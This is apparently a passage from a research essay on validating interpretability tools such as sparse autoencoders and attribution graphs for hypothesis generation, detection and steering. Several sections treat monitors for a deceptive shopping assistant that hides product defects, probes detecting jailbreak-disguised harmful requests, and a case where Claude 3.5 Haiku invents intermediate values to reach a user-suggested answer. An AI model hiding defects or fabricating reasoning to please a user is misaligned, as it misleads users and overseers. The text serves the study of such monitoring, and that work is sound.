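The claim is too strong for the usual evidence. Calling something a "deception feature" suggests that the model uses it to represent deception, and Joshi and colleagues' rating guide puts such claims at the highest causal level. But if a label predicts which texts activate the feature, that shows only an association. *Necessary, Decodable and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (2026) makes a similar point about attention heads, the components that move information between words. Even if a head affects behaviour and carries readable information, researchers shouldn't assign it a meaning without matching intervention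 tests. A more modest claim would be "A feature labelled 'deception' is more active in deceptive text".

"Deceptive text" is still ambiguous, since it could mean a spy novel or a lie to a user. Suppose a company runs a shopping assistant and wants to know when it hides product defects. The company could look for replies that deny a defect which the same model reports correctly when asked neutrally in another conversation. A false answer alone doesn't prove deception, because the model may have misread the product file. This definition would still include some honest mistakes, but people could apply it consistently.

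The company also has to choose which decision the feature will inform. Suppose it wants to select replies for staff to review, which is a detection use. The share of flags that are correct then depends on how common deception is. Say the feature flags 80% of deceptive replies and 1% of honest ones. In a test with 1,000 of each, it flags 800 deceptive replies and 10 honest ones, so about 99% of its flags are correct. In real use, perhaps one reply in 1,000 is deceptive. Out of 100,000 replies, the feature flags 80 of the 100 deceptive ones and 999 honest ones, so only about 7% of its flags are correct.

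That is still very useful for choosing what to review, because staff who read the same number of replies at random would find about one deceptive reply instead of 80. But if the company blocked every flagged reply automatically, it would block more than 12 honest replies for each deceptive one. *Adversarial Pragmatics for AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) treats a change in the base rate as a new use of the results that needs its own evidence.

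The statement should also specify what an unflagged reply means. Lan and colleagues warn about absorption, in which a more specialised feature takes over some of the cases that a general feature should cover. When the assistant hides an expensive fault, a feature for lies about money might activate while the general deception feature stays inactive. The company therefore can't treat an unflagged reply as a sign of honesty, and should keep its other checks.

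Finally, the company needs a reason to use a dictionary. For a known target, Lamsiyah and colleagues recommend starting with a supervised probe, a simple classifier trained on activations from labelled examples. If the probe finds as many deceptive replies, the company might as well use the probe.

With invented names and figures, the repaired statement might be:

> Feature 4127 of dictionary D2, reading layer 20 of model M1, is a detection tool for choosing which of a shopping assistant's replies staff should review. It flags replies that deny a product defect the model correctly reports when asked a neutral question. It covers English conversations about products with a written list of defects. Staff use it alongside random checks and a monitor that reads the text, and do not treat an unflagged reply as honest. On conversations not used to choose the feature or its threshold, it must flag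 at least 80% of these denials and at most 1% of honest replies, and find more denials than a probe trained on the same labels. It is not for detecting other kinds of deception, steering or deciding whether to release a model. If the model, the dictionary or the assistant's instructions change, the tool is no longer valid for this use until the company repeats the tests.

This statement may be false of every existing dictionary, but the company now knows how to test it. It is also much less interesting than the original claim. Safety researchers worry most about a capable model that hides its aims, and the company's tests on shopping conversations provide little evidence about that. A similar statement about hidden aims would be much harder to test, because researchers would first need cases where they knew a model had such aims.

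### Why one dictionary needs several statements

Suppose the company next wants to turn the same feature down to make its assistant more honest. Evidence that the feature detects deception doesn't show that this will work, because a feature that is active during deception may have no effect on it. Even if the feature does affect deception, there may be a better way to steer the assistant.

Work on language identity shows how much this can matter. According to Lamsiyah and colleagues, one group removed language information from a model's text representations to improve multilingual search, and another used such information to control which language a model answers in. In the second group's tests, a simple direction, computed from differences between average activations, scored 84.5 on a combined measure of language and relevance, while the dictionary-based version scored 42.3. The two methods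 acted on different layers, so the dictionary may not explain the whole gap. But the company would have no reason to assume that a feature that detects something well also controls it well.

Successful steering also doesn't show how a model normally works. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers edited a direction with two parts. One part tracked the concept but had no connection to the output, while the other could affect the output but was normally inactive. The edit changed the model's answer by a route that the model hadn't been using. Someone who relied on this result in an audit would misidentify the mechanism, even though the edit worked. Researchers may also wrongly conclude that a model doesn't use a feature, because removing it changes nothing when another pathway does the same job.

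*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) applies an account of validity from educational testing to machine-learning benchmarks. On this account, validity is a property of how a score is interpreted or used, not of the test, and broader conclusions need more evidence. If a single statement covered every use of a dictionary, it would need enough evidence for the most demanding use. A researcher who only wanted ideas for experiments would then have to wait for evidence fit for a safety case.

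What counts as the tool also depends on the use. For suggesting hypotheses, the tool is the whole dictionary, because nobody knows in advance which features will be interesting. For detection, it is one feature or a small group with a threshold, and for steering it also includes how strongly to change those features. In an audit, the tool includes the people who choose and interpret the features, so two teams could reach different conclusions from the same dictionary.

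The statements can share some evidence, such as tests of how well the dictionary rebuilds a particular model's activations. If the company retrains that model, all the statements lapse. If staff start blocking flagged replies automatically, only the detection statement needs to change. With 12 false alarms for every correct one, the company would probably need a much lower error rate before it could start automatic blocking.

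## What evidence is enough when the tool only suggests hypotheses?

Suggesting hypotheses requires less evidence than any other use, because researchers test each suggestion by another method before anyone acts on it. If a sparse dictionary leads a researcher to suspect that a model flatters poets, they can give the model good and bad poems and read the replies, so a wrong suspicion wastes little more than time. In the inequality for biomarkers, *m* (the share of the harm that other safeguards fail to prevent) is therefore very small.

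A tool that only suggests hypotheses still needs some supporting evidence, because the tests of those hypotheses can give wrong results. Suppose a test confirms 80% of true hypotheses and 5% of false ones, and a team tests 1,000 hypotheses from the tool. If 200 are true, the test confirms 160 true ones and 40 false ones, so 80% of the confirmed hypotheses are true. If only 10 are true, it confirms 8 true ones and about 50 false ones, so only about 14% are true. A tool that suggests mostly false hypotheses therefore wastes time and also leads to false results that have passed a test. The evidence for this use has to show that enough of the tool's hypotheses are true to make testing them worthwhile.

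### Anthropic's replacement model

Two papers that Anthropic published in March 2025 are the best-documented case. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) describes the method for building attribution graphs, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku.

The method uses a cross-layer transcoder. An ordinary transcoder imitates one layer's MLP, the part of the layer that processes each word separately. In a cross-layer transcoder, each feature reads the activations at one layer and helps rebuild the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. One feature can replace a chain of near-identical features in successive layers, which makes the graph shorter. The largest transcoder for Haiku has 30 million features, and the largest for a small 18-layer test model has 10 million.

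The replacement model is the original model with the transcoder in place of all the MLPs. The best replacement for the 18-layer model chose the same next word as the original on 50% of test prompts. Ameisen and colleagues left out prompts that the original got wrong or answered with more than 80% confidence, so the figure would probably be higher on ordinary text.

Even so, 50% is too low for the replacement to represent the original. For each prompt they study, the researchers therefore add corrections for the transcoder's errors at every layer and hold the attention patterns fixed. The corrected version always gives the original's output on that prompt. The corrections force this agreement, so it isn't evidence that the two work the same way.

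Ameisen and colleagues compared the mechanisms by making the same changes to the activations in both versions. One layer later, the effects were similar (a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction), but the differences grew over later layers. They also switched off individual features and measured the effect on others. The graphs' estimates of influence had a rank correlation of 0.72 with these effects, which is good enough for deciding which arrows to test first.

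### How often a graph helps

Lindsey and colleagues say the graphs gave them "satisfying insight" on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, a rough estimate that depends on their own judgement of what counts as insight. They also say a trained reader usually understands a successful graph within one or two hours. If the unsuccessful ones take as long, then before any testing a team spends four to eight hours reading for each useful graph, which is little time by the standards of research.

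A failure rate of three in four would be unacceptable in an alarm, but it does less harm in a tool that only suggests hypotheses, because many of the failures are obvious. In one case, Haiku refused a request, written in scrambled letters, for malware. Almost every node on the scrambled words was an error node, so the researchers could see that the graph explained nothing.

Other graphs look complete but omit the important step. When Haiku picks the right date for the end of the Second World War from three options, the graph traces its answer, "B", to a feature that marks the correct option. The graph doesn't show how the model identified that option, because this happens in the attention patterns, which the method takes as given. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) has since added explanations of attention to the graphs. *Finding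 Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* presents another method, ACC++, which looks for the signals that cause attention and needs no replacement model.

### A rhyme chosen in advance

The Dallas example tested a step most people would have guessed. A better example of discovery comes from a poem. The researchers gave Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it continued, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

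The researchers expected the model to improvise, writing the second line and looking for a rhyme only when it reached the end. But in the graph for the word "rabbit", features for the sound of "it" had already activated features for "rabbit" and "habit" at the line break, before the second line began. This suggested that the model picks a rhyming word first and then writes a line that ends with it.

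If the hypothesis is right and the model holds its plan at the line break, changing the plan there should change the last word, and making the same change elsewhere should do nothing. The researchers suppressed "rabbit" and "habit" and added a feature for "green", at one position at a time, and only the change at the line break had an effect. If the model also writes towards the planned word, a new plan should change the words leading up to the last one. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", Haiku wrote a different line that led naturally to "habit". They also inserted "rabbit" or "green" as the plan in 25 other poems, and the line ended with the inserted word in 70% of cases.

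These experiments are good evidence that Haiku can plan a rhyme, but they don't show how often it does. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half the poems they examined. In the other poems, the transcoder may have lacked the right features, or the model may not have planned ahead. Inserting a plan shows only that the model can follow one.

### When the test goes against the graph

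When asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, Haiku responds that it can't find a record of him. In the graph, "unknown name" features activate "can't answer" features. With a famous name such as Michael Jordan, "known answer" features suppress both groups. The researchers predicted that activating the "known answer" features would make Haiku name a sport for Batkin, and it did. But when they activated the "unknown name" features for Jordan, Haiku didn't refuse to answer. They concluded that they had found only part of the mechanism. The tool should be used this way, with the graph suggesting a hypothesis and experiments showing where it is incomplete.

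But some of these experiments are easy to pass. The interventions fix the values of layers up to a chosen point, so some effects on features in those layers must agree with the graph. Lindsey and colleagues therefore give most weight to changes in the model's output. Ameisen and colleagues usually change several features at once, try a range of layers and use the one with the largest effect. These choices make an experiment more likely to appear to confirm a graph.

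A test that doesn't use the transcoder is more convincing, because even a sceptic who distrusts every feature label could accept the result. In one case, a user asked Haiku for help with a problem that involved the cosine of 23,423, which it can't calculate directly, and said that the final answer should be 4. In the graph, Haiku worked backwards from the 4 to invent a value for the cosine. The researchers then changed the suggested answer in the prompt, and Haiku's written reasoning consistently arrived at the new one. When the problem needed only the square root of 0.64, Haiku gave the correct answer whatever the user suggested.

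### Circuits made of neurons

Other researchers have reproduced and extended the graph method. Neuronpedia, a website for interpretability research, lists contributors from Anthropic, Decode, EleutherAI, Goodfire AI and Google DeepMind.

It may be possible to find similar circuits without training anything. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) traced how Llama 3.1 8B, an open model, chooses between verb forms such as "is" and "are". When they kept a circuit of about 200 neurons working and set everything else to its average activity, the model kept almost all of its preference for the right verb form. When they disabled only the circuit, that preference almost disappeared.

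Neurons looked much worse than dictionaries in earlier comparisons. Arora and colleagues attribute this partly to measuring the MLP's output instead of the activity of the neurons inside it. Switching to neuron activity made the circuits about 100 times smaller, and a better estimate of each neuron's influence closed the remaining gap.

Researchers repeated a task like the Dallas one on a different model, using a different method, and found small groups of neurons that map a city to its state. Changing the activity of these neurons changed the model's answer. This makes it less likely that the intermediate step Anthropic found was an artefact of the transcoder.

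Neurons need no training and leave no error nodes, so a team proposing a dictionary should show that it yields better hypotheses than neurons do. The verb experiment doesn't settle which is better for this use, because Arora and colleagues knew in advance which behaviour they wanted to explain.

### Why discovery suits dictionaries

As Peng and colleagues' rule implies, dictionaries are better suited to discovering unknown concepts than to acting on known ones. Someone who doesn't know what to suspect has no examples for training a simple classifier, but a dictionary still provides a list of candidate concepts. The list can be useful even if many entries are wrong, as long as someone checks the interesting ones.

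Lindsey and colleagues make a similar case for circuit tracing. Researchers can often test a hypothesis with simpler tools, but thinking of it will often be the hardest part, especially as models become more complex, and each wrong guess means another experiment. In the poem, the researchers had wrongly guessed that the model was improvising, and if they had designed an experiment around that guess, they might never have looked at the line break.

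The evidence for this argument is mostly that the researchers were surprised. They say they would not have guessed some of the mechanisms, but they also say they "did not formally preregister hypotheses or perform a blinded comparison". In a fairer test, researchers would write down their guesses before opening the graph, then test both those guesses and the ones the graph suggested. This would take little extra work and would show whether the tool adds anything to what a good researcher already suspects.

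### Dictionaries with random parts

A list of readable features can look like a discovery even when the sparse autoencoder learned very little in training. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the usual scores distinguish such cases from real discoveries.

They started with artificial data whose true directions they knew. They drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and summed about 20 of them to make each data point, then trained four types of sparse autoencoder with exactly 3,200 features each. When some directions were much more common than others, as in real models, all four types reproduced about 71% of the variation in the data. But three of them found only 7–9% of the true directions, and the fourth found 43%. Nearly all the directions they found were common ones. This is a problem for discovery because the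 concepts nobody has thought of are likely to include rare ones.

Nobody knows the true features of a real model, so for Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinary dictionaries with three handicapped versions:

- **Frozen decoder:** the features' directions stay random, and training affects only when each feature activates.
- **Frozen encoder:** random weights determine which texts activate each feature, and training affects only its threshold and direction.
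- **Soft-frozen decoder:** the directions start random and have to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their starting points.

The table gives results for one type of autoencoder. Reconstruction is the share of variation in the activations that the dictionary reproduces. Finding a concept means using the single best feature to tell whether a text contains it, where guessing scores 0.50. Editing means changing one fact, such as which country Paris is in, while leaving related facts alone.

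| Dictionary | Reconstruction | Finding a concept | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

They also had a language model label 200 features from each dictionary and checked the labels on 100 texts per feature. The labels correctly predicted whether a text would activate the feature 90% of the time for the ordinary dictionary and 88% for the soft-frozen one.

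Korznikov and colleagues summarise these results by saying that the baselines "match" fully trained dictionaries, which is a little too strong. They use the best baseline for each measure, and no single baseline was best on all of them. Across two types of autoencoder and three sets of activations, full training was significantly better in all 30 comparisons on reconstruction, 21 of 30 on finding concepts and 20 of 30 on editing.

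Soft-frozen features may also have learned a good deal, because their directions are freer to move than the name suggests. A similarity of 0.8 lets a direction turn by up to 37 degrees, enough to reach a similarity of 0.6 with a direction that was originally at right angles to it. Two random directions in this model typically have a similarity of about 0.02.

Even with these objections, a label score of 0.9 doesn't show that training has found the model's own features, because a dictionary that had to stay close to random directions scored almost as well. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of the scores and "not a verdict against SAEs as a paradigm". They didn't test transcoders, so their results don't show how Anthropic's graphs would compare with a frozen version.

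On another test, learned features did clearly better than random ones. Ma, Mei and Sala (2026), in *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*, removed different combinations of the 16 most active features on a prompt and measured how well the features' separate effects on the model's behaviour added up to their combined effect. For subject–verb agreement in one model, adding up the separate effects left about 2% of the variation unexplained, compared with 12% when the same features were randomly rotated within the space they span. The learned features did better in all 18 combinations of model and behaviour. This test shows that the particular directions matter, but since the rotated directions were mixtures of learned ones, it doesn't show that a frozen dictionary would have done worse.

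The minimum standard is therefore a comparison with a random baseline, because a dictionary's score means little without one. Korznikov and colleagues recommend training all three frozen versions on the same data and comparing them with the new dictionary on each measure separately. Each of their dictionaries took about 12 hours on one graphics processor, so this is practical for small models. For larger ones, *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders in a Structured Continuous Model* offers a check that takes less computation, comparing the chosen feature with others picked at random. This shows whether the feature stands out from the others, but not whether training the dictionary achieved anything.

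### A draft statement

Suppose a team wants to know why its model abandons correct answers when users object. The statement below fills in the template's nine fields, using invented names and figures.

| Field | Statement |
|---|---|
| Tool and version | Cross-layer transcoder T1, with 10 million features, and the attribution graphs built from it |
| Model and layer | Model M1, first release, all layers |
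| Category of use | Suggesting hypotheses |
| Decision served | Which experiments the team runs next |
| Population | Short English conversations in which M1 first answers correctly and the user then objects |
| Used alongside | At least one test of each lead that does not use T1, such as rewording the objection. If the test and the graph disagree, the team drops or revises the lead. |
| Performance required | More confirmed leads than a frozen version of T1 produces; labels that correctly sort at least 80% of new texts, including hard cases; a record of every lead and its result |
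| Excluded uses | Stating an untested lead as a fact about M1; estimating how common a mechanism is; concluding that M1 lacks a mechanism because no graph shows it; detection, steering, audits and release decisions |
| Events that end validity | A new release of M1 or a new version of T1. Old leads become ideas to test again. |

For the random baseline, the team could take 20 leads from T1 and 20 from the frozen version, mix them, and test them without knowing which dictionary each came from. Suppose 8 of T1's leads hold up and 3 of the frozen version's do. If the two dictionaries were equally good, T1 would come out at least that far ahead about 8% of the time. That is enough evidence for choosing where to look for ideas, though it would be weak evidence for releasing a model.

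The label check has to include hard cases because ordinary texts can make a wrong label look right. When Ameisen and colleagues studied how Haiku adds, they took one feature to mean "the sum ends in 5", but it responded to adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. Both descriptions fit 36 + 59, so the mistake shows only on a sum such as 37 + 58, which ends in 5 but doesn't add a 6 and a 9. The team needs to check only the labels it plans to follow up, not all 10 million. This check can't replace the random baseline, since a frozen dictionary might well pass it too.

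Recording failed leads takes the least work of the three requirements. Before each test, the team writes down the lead and what result would count against it. Without a record of the failures, nobody can tell whether eight confirmed leads came from 20 attempts or 500. Anthropic's estimate that a quarter of the graphs were informative is an informal version of such a record, and it helps other researchers far more than another successful example would have.

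### When people quote a lead as a finding

The main risk in this use comes when someone else repeats the hypothesis. Lindsey and colleagues call their case studies "existence proofs" and warn that the selection is biased towards cases where their tools worked. But a reader could easily shorten the poem result to "Claude plans its rhymes", and another could cite that as a reason to think the model plans everything it writes. People would then be relying on a graph for a conclusion nobody had tested. Joshi and colleagues found that about half of the claims they sampled could be read as claiming more than the evidence supported, which suggests that such misreadings happen easily.

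The excluded-uses field addresses this by listing in advance the sentences that the team may be tempted to write but can't. Under the draft statement, the team can write "a graph suggested that M1 gives way because it treats the objection as new information, and we have not tested this", but not "M1 gives way because it treats the objection as new information". If the hypothesis passes its tests, the team can publish the finding, but should cite the experiments and the conversations they covered, not the graph. If one of those experiments changed T1's own features, the finding still depends partly on T1, so the statement calls for a test that doesn't use T1.

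The field also rules out treating a feature's absence from a graph as evidence that the model isn't using the concept. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with the word "during" and looked for a feature that was active on all of them. They found none, because the transcoder had divided the concept among several narrower features. Someone who searched a graph for one of those features and didn't find it could wrongly conclude that the model wasn't about to say "during". The same mistake about a feature for deceiving users would be much more serious.

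An exclusion works only if people read it, and companies seem to use the kidney panel for reassurance even though its context-of-use statement is narrower. A statement kept in a separate file would do even less to stop someone from quoting an attractive graph. The team could print on the graph itself whether the hypothesis is untested, has failed, or has been confirmed on a stated number of prompts.

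## What evidence is needed to detect or steer a known concept?

Detecting a known concept and steering a model with it need separate evidence, because a feature that does one well may do the other badly.

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) measured both detection and steering, using 500 concepts from the published labels of dictionary features. Each concept had 144 training texts, half of them containing the concept. The detection test included hard cases, such as texts that use a related word in a different sense. In the steering test, two versions of Google's Gemma 2 model answered ordinary instructions while the researchers steered them towards the concept. A language model then rated each answer from 0 to 2 for fluency, for following the instruction and for including the concept. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so it is zero if any of them is zero.

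The detection scores in the table are AUROCs. An AUROC is the chance that a method ranks a random text with the concept above a random text without it, and guessing gives 0.5.

| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting a language model | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, a light form of fine-tuning | Not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, a direction trained for both uses | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means: average activations with the concept, minus the average without | 0.942 | 0.239 |
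| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Dictionary feature chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Dictionary feature chosen with the training texts | 0.917 | 0.157 |

The linear probe is among the best methods for detecting a concept but one of the worst for steering it. Choosing the dictionary feature using training texts instead of its label raised the detection score from 0.695 to 0.917 but slightly lowered the steering score.

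### Dictionary features against ordinary probes

Bad labels explain much of the dictionary's low detection score in AxBench. But even the better-chosen features only matched the 0.914 scored by a classifier that counts words and uses nothing from inside the model.

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested dictionaries more fully. They collected 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as telling whether a headline ran on the front page, and used five methods to train ordinary probes on a model's activations. They also trained probes on the 16 or 128 dictionary features that differed most between the two classes. For each task, they picked the method that did best on validation data and scored it on new data. They did this once with the dictionary probes among the options and once without. This matches the situation of an engineer who can use any tool but can't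 see the test results in advance.

With plenty of balanced data, the dictionary probes were chosen on 14 of the 113 tasks, and including them as an option made the average result slightly worse. The researchers had expected dictionaries to help when data was poor, so they compared the two kinds of probe with as few as two training examples, with one class made rare, and with some examples mislabeled. Dictionaries gave no meaningful advantage on average in any of these conditions.

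They did no better when the test texts differed from the training texts. One feature, labelled as responding to mentions of living rooms, detected the phrase in English with a score of 0.99. It scored 0.64 on French translations because it didn't respond to the French phrase at all. A context-of-use statement that leaves out the language would hide this failure.

Researchers at Anthropic had earlier reported that dictionary probes have a small advantage when they use each feature's highest activity anywhere in a text. When Kantamneni and colleagues tried this on 60 tasks, dictionary probes beat ordinary probes 19.6% of the time, up from 2.2% when both read only the last word. The figure fell to 8.7% when they gave the ordinary probes a good way to read the whole text too, so more than half of the apparent advantage had come from a weak comparator.

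Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested a use closer to safety work, detecting requests with harmful intent. They trained probes on requests disguised with four kinds of jailbreak and tested them on requests from other sources, disguised with two new kinds. They also included harmless requests that look harmful, such as asking the model to repeat a dangerous question in capital letters. An ordinary linear probe scored 0.999 on the new data. The best single dictionary feature couldn't fit the training data. Probes with about 20 features could, but they did distinctly worse on the new jailbreaks. Training the dictionary further on conversations closed only about half the gap.

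The dictionary loses relevant information, which is part of the problem. When the team trained linear probes on activations rebuilt by the dictionary, the score fell by about 0.05 on the new data, compared with 0.002 on data like the training set. A test using only data like the training set would have missed most of this loss. The team made dictionary research a lower priority because of these and similar findings, but kept dictionaries for exploring data.

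Dictionaries look more promising when nobody has examples of what to detect. Chen, Kur and colleagues (2026), in *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection*, built detectors from safe prompts only. One version groups safe prompts with similar features into clusters. It flags a new prompt if it is far from the centre of the nearest cluster, counting only the features that are most often active. On four of six models, one of their two versions was the best method that used no unsafe examples, and on the other two it was close to the best.

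But the advantage over a standard statistical distance was often tiny. On Gemma 4, the better version scored 0.904 and the standard distance 0.901. These detectors measure how unusual a prompt is, so a harmless request on an odd subject could trigger one. A linear probe trained on unsafe examples scored between 0.972 and 0.993 across the six models. The detectors are therefore a reasonable supplement to a probe for catching new kinds of attack, but a poor replacement for one when the attack is already known.

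### When real cases are rare

As in the shopping assistant example, most of a detector's alarms can be false when real cases are rare, and the problem grows as they become rarer. Suppose a detector has 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity, and one conversation in 10,000 is a real case. Write *Se* for sensitivity, *Sp* for specificity and *π* for the share of conversations that are real cases. The share of alarms that are real is

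$$\frac{Se\,\pi}{Se\,\pi + (1-Sp)(1-\pi)}$$

If a million conversations contain 100 real cases, a detector that catches 90 of them and flags 1% of the rest will also raise 9,999 false alarms. Only 90 of its 10,089 alarms, about 0.9%, will be real.

The detector may still be fit for selecting conversations for a reviewer. The reviewer would read about 112 flagged conversations for each real case, compared with 10,000 if they were picked at random. At two minutes each, reading all the flagged conversations would take about 336 hours. A company might accept that workload for a serious harm, or it might rank the alarms and read only the strongest.

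The same detector is unfit for automatic blocking because it would block 111 harmless conversations for every real case it stopped. For even half the alarms to be real, specificity would have to reach about 99.991%. To show that with 95% confidence, a company would need to test more than 33,000 harmless conversations without one false alarm. AxBench included a test in which only about 1% of texts contained the concept, but it added just 3,600 negative texts, far too few to support this use.

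A high AUROC can hide the problem. A detector that ranks every real case above 99.9% of harmless conversations but below the remaining 0.1% has an AUROC of 0.999. Yet in the same million conversations, about 1,000 harmless ones would rank above all 100 real cases, so a threshold low enough to catch any real case would produce at least 1,000 false alarms. Chen and colleagues also report how many unsafe prompts their detectors catch when 5% of safe ones raise an alarm. This is more informative, but at that rate a million conversations would produce about 50,000 false alarms.

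### Steering against a prompt

In AxBench, prompting the model to include a concept worked much better than changing a dictionary feature. Later work has shown that dictionaries perform better than the benchmark suggested, but still not as well as prompting.

*SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) traces part of the poor result to the choice of features. Features that respond to particular words in the input are more common in a model's early layers, while features that make particular words more likely in the output are more common in its late layers. Few features do both strongly. Turning up one early-layer feature that responded reliably to the word "primary" had no useful effect, and eventually the model began repeating "school school school".

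One way to find features that affect the output is to amplify each one while the model processes a neutral phrase ("In my experience,") and check whether the words associated with the feature become more likely. Keeping only the features that did well on this check raised AxBench scores from 0.191 to 0.546 at one layer of the larger Gemma model and from 0.140 to 0.470 at another. LoRA had scored about 0.6 and prompting about 1.07.

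The filter accounts for only part of the improvement, since the researchers' own features already scored 0.293 and 0.387 without it. Filtering out features presumably also removes their concepts from the test, so the higher averages would cover concepts that are easier to steer. A company that needs to steer one particular concept can't drop it from the test.

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, relabelled features by matching them to the tags that users put on Stack Exchange posts. The best matches steered the larger Gemma model about as well as LoRA, but not as well as prompting. The same approach did not steer Llama 3.1 8B well. They call feature steering "controlled damage" and think it is more useful in research than in a finished product.

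In one example, with an "alcohol" feature turned up, the model correctly translated "good evening" into French and then warned the user to drink responsibly. The judge gave this answer 1.5 out of 2. A high AxBench score can therefore mean that the concept appeared in the answer, even if no one would want it there.

Choosing which features to steer with remains difficult. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports that some random subsets of highly ranked features steer better than the top-ranked features used together. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) first discarded features with little effect on the output. Among the rest, the share that didn't respond at any strength tested still ranged from 2.7% at one layer of a 9-billion-parameter model to 46% at a later one.

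AxBench does not compare steering with prompting when a user argues with the model or tells it to ignore its instructions. Steering might work better in that situation, so a company that expects such users has a reason to try it, but the company would have to run the comparison itself.

### Validating a feature for reading and for writing

A feature can pass a common test and still be useless as a detector. Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, audited dictionaries of a very small artificial model that had to compress 32 known features into 8 numbers. The model dropped ten features and represented the other 22 well, so Bal knew exactly which features a dictionary should find.

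Researchers often count a feature as found if some entry in the dictionary points in nearly the same direction, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.90. This compares directions in the decoder. Whether an entry becomes active depends on the encoder, which the test ignores. Bal therefore sets out four levels of validation:

| Check | What it establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity to a known direction | The dictionary contains a matching direction | Whether the entry is ever active when the concept is present |
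| Firing screen: run texts with the concept through the encoder | The entry is active when it should be | Whether it is also active for other things |
| Ablation: switch the entry off | The entry carries this concept and little else, so a monitor can read it | Whether turning it up or down would steer the concept |
| Steering: set the entry to a chosen value | Changing the entry moves this concept and little else | Whether the entry is active when the concept occurs naturally |

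For the last two checks, Bal divides the change in the target feature by the average change in all the others. A ratio near 1 means the edit changed the target about as much as it changed the other features on average. In a well-trained dictionary, the median ratio for ablation was about 134.

In a dictionary that Bal deliberately degraded, the best-matching entry for 17 of the 22 features (77%) was silent, meaning it was never active when the feature was present. Bal describes these matches as candidates for "acting-on-noise". The paper's abstract misleadingly presents the 77% as a share of features that passed the 0.90 test. Few features in that dictionary passed, and Bal identifies only one of the 17 as having done so. When Bal retrained everything under stricter controls, 18 of the 22 features passed, and 3 of those 18 (17%) had silent entries. In the well-trained dictionary, 2 of the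 22 features had silent entries, both with cosine similarities above 0.999.

Those two features and the three in the retrained degraded dictionary failed for the same reason. Suppose a model represents hot and cold as opposite directions along one line. The dictionary learns a single entry for the line, and its encoder lets through only positive values, so the entry is active for hot and inactive for cold. The usual similarity test ignores the sign, so it counts both concepts as found. A monitor using this entry would never detect cold, although pushing the entry in the negative direction would still steer the model's output toward cold.

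In all five cases, the ablation effect was exactly zero while the steering ratio was between 143 and 310, so each feature passed for writing and failed completely for reading. The five cases are not fully independent, because they come from three pairs of opposites, two of which appear in both dictionaries. The audit found no feature that reads well and writes badly, but the "primary" feature that Arad and colleagues describe is one.

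We shouldn't expect these rates to hold in a large model. Bal also tried 83 concepts on a published dictionary for GPT-2, relaxing the similarity threshold to 0.5. Seven passed, and one of those had a silent entry. With only seven concepts, the true rate of silent entries could be anywhere from under 1% to nearly 60%.

Bal advises teams to validate a feature separately for reading and writing, and to repeat the validation whenever they retrain the dictionary. The audit supports repeating it, since retraining with the same settings changed all the exact counts. Each validated dictionary should be used only with the model version and kind of data it was tested on. The firing screen takes a single pass over some texts, so teams have little reason to skip it. Bal also recommends using features only to send cases for closer review, and never letting a feature's activity or inactivity trigger an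 automatic action.

### Why watching a feature doesn't reveal what changing it will do

Bal's tests show that detecting a concept and steering it do not always succeed together. Guo, Li and Chen (2026) prove in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* that observations of a model, however many, are not enough in general to determine what an intervention will do.

Suppose two features are always active together in ordinary text, but the model's output depends only on the second. Correlations, differences in average activity and trained probes would all rate them the same, even though changing the first does nothing. The proof generalises this example. Ordinary text shows how the output varies only for the combinations of activity that occur in it. An edit usually moves the model outside those combinations, and many models that fit the observed data equally well would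 respond differently to it. Observation alone therefore can't establish even whether the edit would raise or lower the output.

Researchers can do better because they have the model itself. Let *H* be the activations, *F*(*H*) the output of interest, such as the log-probability of an answer, and Δ(*H*) the planned edit. For a small edit, the average effect is approximately

$$\alpha = \mathbb{E}\left[\Delta(H)^{\top}\,\nabla F(H)\right]$$

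The gradient ∇*F* measures how sensitive the output is to each activation, and one backward pass through the model computes it for each prompt.

Guo and colleagues compared this estimate with predictions from probes across four models and eleven tasks. When they switched off single features, the gradient correctly predicted whether the output would rise or fall in 91–97% of the cases where it changed, while the probes did so in 17–35%. The probes scored below 50% partly because a prediction of no change counted as wrong. The probes read only the last word of the prompt, and many of the features were active only earlier.

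For example, Gemma gave "Turkish" a probability of 0.349 on the prompt "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Switching off the feature that a discovery method ranked first barely changed that probability, while switching off the one ranked 23rd raised it to 0.403. The researchers picked this example after seeing their results, so it doesn't show how common such cases are.

The gradient remained a good guide for pushes of up to a feature's highest observed activity. At five times that amount, it was badly wrong for most features. A team can use gradients to choose which features to try, but it has to test the chosen edit at the strength it will use.

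### Two draft statements

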